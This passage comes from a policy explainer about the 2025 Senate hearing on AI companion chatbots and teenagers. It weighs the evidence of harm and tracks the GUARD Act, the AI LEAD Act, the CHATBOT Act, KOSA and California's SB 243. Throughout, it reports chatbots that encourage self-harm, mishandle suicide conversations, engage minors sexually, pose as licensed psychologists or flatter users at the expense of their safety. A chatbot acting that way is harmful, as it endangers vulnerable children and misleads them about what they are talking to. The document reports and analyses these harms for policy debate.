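**Chatbots posing as psychologists.** Here Prinstein had direct evidence about a product. A Character.AI character presenting itself as a psychologist had taken part in millions of chats, and his association had asked the FTC to investigate. Most states restrict the title "psychologist" to licensed professionals, but most of those states let anyone use "therapist". He had no data on how many teenagers used chatbots for therapy and relied on what college students told him. The Government Accountability Office's figure on young people seeking mental health advice from chatbots suggests he was right to worry about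 the scale.

### From unsafe replies to widespread harm

Torney called the cases at the hearing "just the tip of the iceberg" and spoke of a crisis affecting millions. Millions of teenagers use these products, but neither expert could say how many of them the products had harmed.

A case history like Adam Raine's can show what a chatbot wrote to a real child and what happened afterwards, and it can reveal a danger nobody had thought to test for. But it doesn't show what the child would have done without the chatbot, or how many others had similar conversations and came to no harm. In a product test, researchers can send the same message repeatedly and count the bad replies, but they choose the messages, and no vulnerable teenager reads the replies. A survey can estimate how many teenagers use chatbots and how they feel, but a single survey cannot establish whether chatbots made teenagers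 lonely or whether lonely teenagers turned to chatbots.

These results can't simply be multiplied together to estimate how many teenagers are at risk. Combining the 12 percent of teenagers who use companions for emotional support with the four in five conversations about suicide that Meta AI mishandles would give a large number, but it would assume that those teenagers use Meta AI, talk about suicide and write like the testers.

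The research on loneliness is less one-sided than the hearing was. Prinstein wrote that studies of adolescents consistently link the use of AI companions with loneliness and poorer mental health, and that other research suggests companions make loneliness worse over time. His only citation for this is an unpublished manuscript whose title refers to young adults, though he counts people up to about 25 as adolescents. He acknowledged that some studies of adults found short-term relief.

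Torney was less willing to concede this. He called the claim that companions reduce loneliness and provide emotional support "false and dangerous", but his footnote cites a Harvard Business School working paper called *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. His tests cannot refute that paper because they measured unsafe replies, not loneliness, and a chatbot could comfort most of its users while seriously harming a few.

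Robb and Mann's survey also found signs of benefit. Thirty-nine percent of companion users said they had practised social skills with a companion and then used them in real life, most often starting conversations. But 34 percent had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, and 33 percent had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. These are teenagers' own reports, and nobody checked whether their social skills had improved.

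Later surveys have the same limits. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86 percent used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. More than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. Frequent users reported more loneliness, but the survey does not show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. The 86 percent figure is not evidence that companion use has grown since 2025, because it covers every kind of AI and a wider age range.

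The October 2026 tests of ChatGPT's teen mode suggest that crisis responses remain unreliable. ChatGPT made referrals when they were warranted far more often than Meta AI had in earlier tests, but the two sets of tests used different products and prompts, so comparing them does not show that the industry has improved.

Prinstein acknowledged the lack of evidence on AI's long-term effects, telling Britt, "We need desperately more research". In *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein* (2025), he wrote that only studies following children for years could turn "theory-based predictions" into "hard evidence". He also proposed experiments comparing how teenagers handle a disagreement with a person and with an agreeable chatbot. For much of this work, researchers would need conversation data that only the companies have.

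He did not think Congress should wait for the results, and he was right about some measures. Congress does not need a ten-year study to decide that a chatbot should not help a child plan a suicide. A ban on AI companions for all minors needs more evidence, because it would also take the companions away from teenagers who use them harmlessly or benefit from them.

### What they asked Congress to do

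Britt asked each witness for the one change that would matter most. Torney answered, "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." His written testimony also asked for legal liability when AI harms children, mandatory safety testing with public reporting of failures, and freedom for states to make their own AI rules.

Torney's written answers to senators in October were less absolute. He wrote that companies should not offer children companions that can, for example, encourage self-harm, have sexual conversations or put validation ahead of safety. That would still allow companions that can't do these things, though his own tests suggest that few existing ones would qualify.

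Prinstein asked Britt for four things: frequent reminders that AI is not human, a ban on chatbots calling themselves therapists, a ban on using and selling children's data, and clear rules on who is liable for harm. In writing, he also asked for independent testing before release, protective default settings and research funding. He would let teenagers keep using chatbots but wanted companies to redesign them to flatter users less.

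Torney's approach depends on companies being able to tell who is under 18, which OpenAI's system often failed to do in the 2026 tests. Prinstein's reminders would be easier to introduce, but they may not do much by themselves. Character.AI said its chats already included them, and the harm Doe alleges happened anyway.

Torney wanted Congress to ban forced arbitration for AI products that minors use and to let families sue. When asked about arbitration, Prinstein said it was outside his expertise.

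## Which bills and laws followed, and where do they stand?

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any of the chatbot bills introduced by its members around the time of the hearing. Committees approved several, and the House passed a package that includes rules for chatbots. The law families can already use is California's, which the state legislature finished work on five days before the parents testified.

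### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act (S. 3062) on 28 October 2025 with four co-sponsors. By May 2026, twenty senators had signed on, including every senator present at the hearing except Klobuchar. Torney had asked for a ban on AI companions for everyone under 18 and a requirement that companies check ages, and the bill would do roughly that.

The original *GUARD Act* (2025) defined a companion as any chatbot that gives human-like replies and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The Judiciary Committee's *GUARD Act* (2026) replaced this with a test of how the chatbot behaves. A companion must simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. It must also show lasting affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient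 being, fictional character or "social entity".

Character.AI's characters clearly fit this definition, but it's less clear whether ChatGPT does. Under the first version, OpenAI could have argued that it designed ChatGPT as an assistant. The second version doesn't depend on what a chatbot was designed to be, so ChatGPT might count as a companion partway through a conversation, when a teenager confides in it and it answers warmly. The second version is narrower in most respects, but it may cover Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT better than the first did.

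The committee cut back the age checks much further. The original bill required every user of a general chatbot to have an account and a verified age, but the committee's version requires this only for companion chatbots. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, and check again periodically. They could not rely on a typed birth date alone. They could accept an identity document, age information that a bank, app store or device maker had taken from one, or another "commercially reasonable method".

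Other rules cover general-purpose chatbots and users of all ages. A chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI, and could never claim to be human or a licensed professional. The committee dropped a requirement to repeat the AI notice every 30 minutes, although Prinstein had asked for frequent reminders.

The bill would also create two federal crimes, punishable by fines. One covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or describe it to them erotically, and the other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-injury or violence. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knew about this behaviour or recklessly disregarded it.

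The committee raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence but made the self-harm crime harder to prove. The original bill also protected adults, and it covered a chatbot that "encourages" or "promotes" suicide. The committee removed those verbs, so a company could argue that a chatbot that merely validated a teenager's suicidal thoughts had not induced anything.

The US attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the rules on age checks, disclosure and companions. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop violations. Families would get no new right to sue, even though Hawley had said at the hearing that companies would not change until they faced juries.

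The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* gives the vote as 22–0. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026). The bill reached the full Senate's calendar on 11 May, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it since.

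### Objections to the GUARD Act

To identify minors, a company has to check adults' ages too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the methods named in the revised bill still depend on a person's real identity. Millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank, and others may stop using a chatbot rather than identify themselves. The bill limits what data companies can collect, requires encryption and forbids them to sell or share the data, which reduces the risk of misuse but can't restore users' anonymity.

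The committee's text requires only periodic checks and sets no frequency for them. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* overstates the burden by reporting that users would have to produce identification, biometric data or financial data every time they talked to a companion.

Before the vote, EFF also warned that companies would block teenagers from homework tools and customer service chatbots to avoid the risk of a fine. The committee's changes address much of this concern, since a shop's chatbot would need no age check unless it behaved like a companion, and the bill exempts chatbots that can only discuss a narrow subject. But the bill does not define "social entity", and a cautious company might still block teenagers rather than risk a fine of $250,000 per violation. EFF also complained that the original bill did not let parents consent to their child's use of a companion or give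 adults a right to appeal if the system mistook them for minors, and the new text does not change this.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes an alternative from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Parents would mark a device as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark and block the child. Adults would not have to prove their age. This would suit parents like Doe, who had already set up parental controls, but it would not protect children whose parents never mark their devices. It would also have done little for Doe's son unless the law had restricted Character.AI by age, because the app store rated the app suitable from age 12.

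The sponsors reply that chatbots have drawn minors into sexual exchanges and encouraged some to kill themselves, The Record reported. The bill calls protecting children from AI companions "a compelling governmental interest". That phrase comes from the test that courts apply to many restrictions on speech, which also requires the government to show that a law restricts no more speech than necessary.

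In August 2026 Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, noted that the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas age verification law in 2025 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). That law concerned pornography, which states can already keep from children. The GUARD Act's ban on AI companions would also block conversations that are lawful for a 16-year-old, so the ruling gives the Act only limited support.

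### The AI LEAD Act

On 29 September 2025, Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Durbin had announced at the hearing. The bill would settle Blumenthal's question about products and services, at least for lawsuits under the Act, by treating every AI system as a product. Its definition of an AI system extends far beyond chatbots to almost any software that uses an algorithm to help make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

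A person harmed by an AI system could sue its developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The last ground, strict liability, would not require proof of carelessness. Harm would include physical injury, death, financial loss and emotional distress. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and groups of victims could sue as well. A business that uses someone else's AI would be liable mainly if it had substantially changed or deliberately misused the system, or if the developer could not be made to pay.

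Companies could not use their terms and conditions to waive a user's rights, rule out a "forum or procedure" or unreasonably limit their liability. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the manufacturer. The bill's endorsers include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center. Lawyers in both groups could expect more work from the bill. The bill's findings state as fact that teenagers "tragically died after being exploited by an artificial intelligence chatbot", though no jury had decided this.

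If the bill became law and a mother whose son had the same experience as Doe's son then sued Character Technologies, she would have to prove that her claims were more likely than not to be true. Doe's own suit would not qualify because she filed it in 2024.

To prove careless design, she would generally have to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. She could propose a version for minors that refuses sexual roleplay and stops playing the character when a child mentions self-harm. Federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a later safety measure, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, as proof of a defect. She could use the ban to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denied that.

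To hold the company liable for a missing warning, she would have to show that it knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The bill would make it harder for the company to argue that the risk was obvious, because it presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18. The company could point to its reminders that the characters were not real, and she could answer that the reminders did not mention self-harm.

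Causation would still be her biggest problem. On every ground, she would have to show that the company's failure was a proximate cause of her son's injuries, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. The bill lets a court infer a defect from the type of accident only if defects ordinarily cause such accidents. Self-harm has many other causes, so this probably wouldn't help her. She would need evidence from the chats, the timing and expert witnesses, much as Doe did.

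The arbitration clause probably would not bind her, because it rules out the courts as a forum and the bill would make such terms unenforceable. However, the word "arbitration" never appears in the bill. An older federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and the Supreme Court has required a clear statement from Congress before setting that law aside. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Court enforced an arbitration clause even though a consumer protection law barred consumers from waiving their rights under it. The company would certainly cite that case, but Durbin could prevent the argument by adding a sentence that names arbitration. A $100 cap on damages would be easier to defeat, because $100 is hard to defend as a reasonable limit for a child's serious injury.

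The AI LEAD Act would apply to new lawsuits even if the harm occurred before the bill became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this raises fairness and due process concerns, because companies would face rules that did not exist when they acted. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still lists the bill as "Introduced".

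### Parental controls, audits and privacy

Other bills would let minors keep using chatbots under supervision. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the CHAT Act in September 2025, apparently early in the month, before the hearing. The *CHAT Act* (2025) would make companies monitor companion chats for suicidal thoughts and send crisis line details to the user and to a linked parent's account. At least once an hour, users would see a notice that they were not talking to a human. In July 2026 Husted and the New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim introduced another bill, which would also prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

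Cruz and three colleagues introduced the similarly named CHATBOT Act on 28 April 2026. According to eWeek, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a parent's family account, and a teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account. Parents could limit time and turn off notifications and rewards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) adds that the National Science Foundation would study how chatbots affect children's mental health and relationships, similar to the research Prinstein wanted.

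These account rules apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, so a company might try to avoid them by not finding out users' ages. The Reason Foundation, in *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, instead expects that companies would have to verify ages and collect more data. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that the government would decide how parents supervise teenagers. Family accounts could have alerted parents like Garcia, but they might also deter a teenager whose problems are at home from asking for help.

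The SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) puts more of the burden on companies. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on 23 June 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before release, undergo annual independent safety audits and stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependence in children. The Commerce Committee later moved parts of the bill into the CHATBOT Act, including a ban on materially helping a minor plan a suicide and a duty to alert parents. The Office of Senator John Curtis's list of the borrowed provisions does not include the audits, which were the part closest to Doe's request for independent certification.

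On 5 August 2026, the Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act and three other bills by voice vote. One of the three, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long a chatbot could use what a minor had told it. Casper (2026), in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*, reports that the default limit is 30 days, which parents could extend. That would restrict the kind of memory that Garcia and Raine blamed for drawing their sons in. But EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes that the committee removed the bill's private right of action, which would have let injured people sue under the law themselves. The other two bills are the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and one that orders a study of AI toys.

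### The dispute over a duty of care

KOSA is mainly about social media, games, messaging and video streaming, and it is unclear whether it would cover a standalone chatbot. The House combined its own version of KOSA with its chatbot rules in one package, the KIDS Act, which passed 267–117 on 29 June 2026. The package would require parental controls for chatbots. The version that a House committee approved in March also required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, suggest a break after three hours and never pose as licensed professionals, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*.

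The Senate's KOSA, from Blackburn and Blumenthal, contains a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms to users, including suicide, eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The House bill's standard is "reasonable policies" on a list of harms that includes violent threats, sexual exploitation and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A platform could arguably meet that standard with a sensible policy while keeping a harmful design. Blackburn called the House version "toothless", and MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) quotes Blumenthal calling it "dead in the Senate".

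Opponents of the duty of care fear that platforms would protect themselves by removing lawful posts about subjects like depression. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called KOSA "a dangerous assault on free speech", Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. The fear is reasonable because it is much harder to tell which posts foreseeably cause depression than which ones sell drugs.

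The House and Senate have come closer on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. House negotiators rewrote their bill in June so that states could pass stricter laws, including, according to Democrat Frank Pallone, laws that impose a duty of care. Children in states without stricter laws would have only the weaker federal standard.

Shortly before the October recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported on 9 October that the House and Senate still disagreed most about the duty of care. KOSA has 75 co-sponsors and would probably pass the Senate if Senate leaders gave it floor time, but the House would still have to agree. No deal or floor vote appears to have followed in November or early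 December.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill, including the KIDS Act and the bills that won unanimous committee votes, will lapse if both chambers have not passed it in the same form by then. Members can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again. The AI LEAD Act will also need a new Democratic sponsor, because Durbin did not seek re-election.

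### California's SB 243

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and the legislature gave it final approval on 11 September. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature had therefore settled the bill's requirements before the Senate hearing, which could at most have influenced Newsom's decision to sign.

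The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users in danger to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest taking a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

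From July 2027, operators must report annually how many crisis referrals they made. This count will have the same weakness as OpenAI's count of referrals in Adam Raine's case.

SB 243 includes a private right of action, which the GUARD Act lacks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. It is unclear how often families have sued under it so far. A parent would have to show that the operator broke one of the law's fairly modest rules and that the violation caused the injury.

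On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which the legislature had also passed before the hearing. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, have sexual conversations or cause certain other harms. Torney took a similar position in his written answers to the senators that month. Newsom said the restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no company can guarantee what a language model will write, but supporters could answer that companies should not offer children a companion with that flaw.

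New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and Ambrose counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in state legislatures by August 2026.
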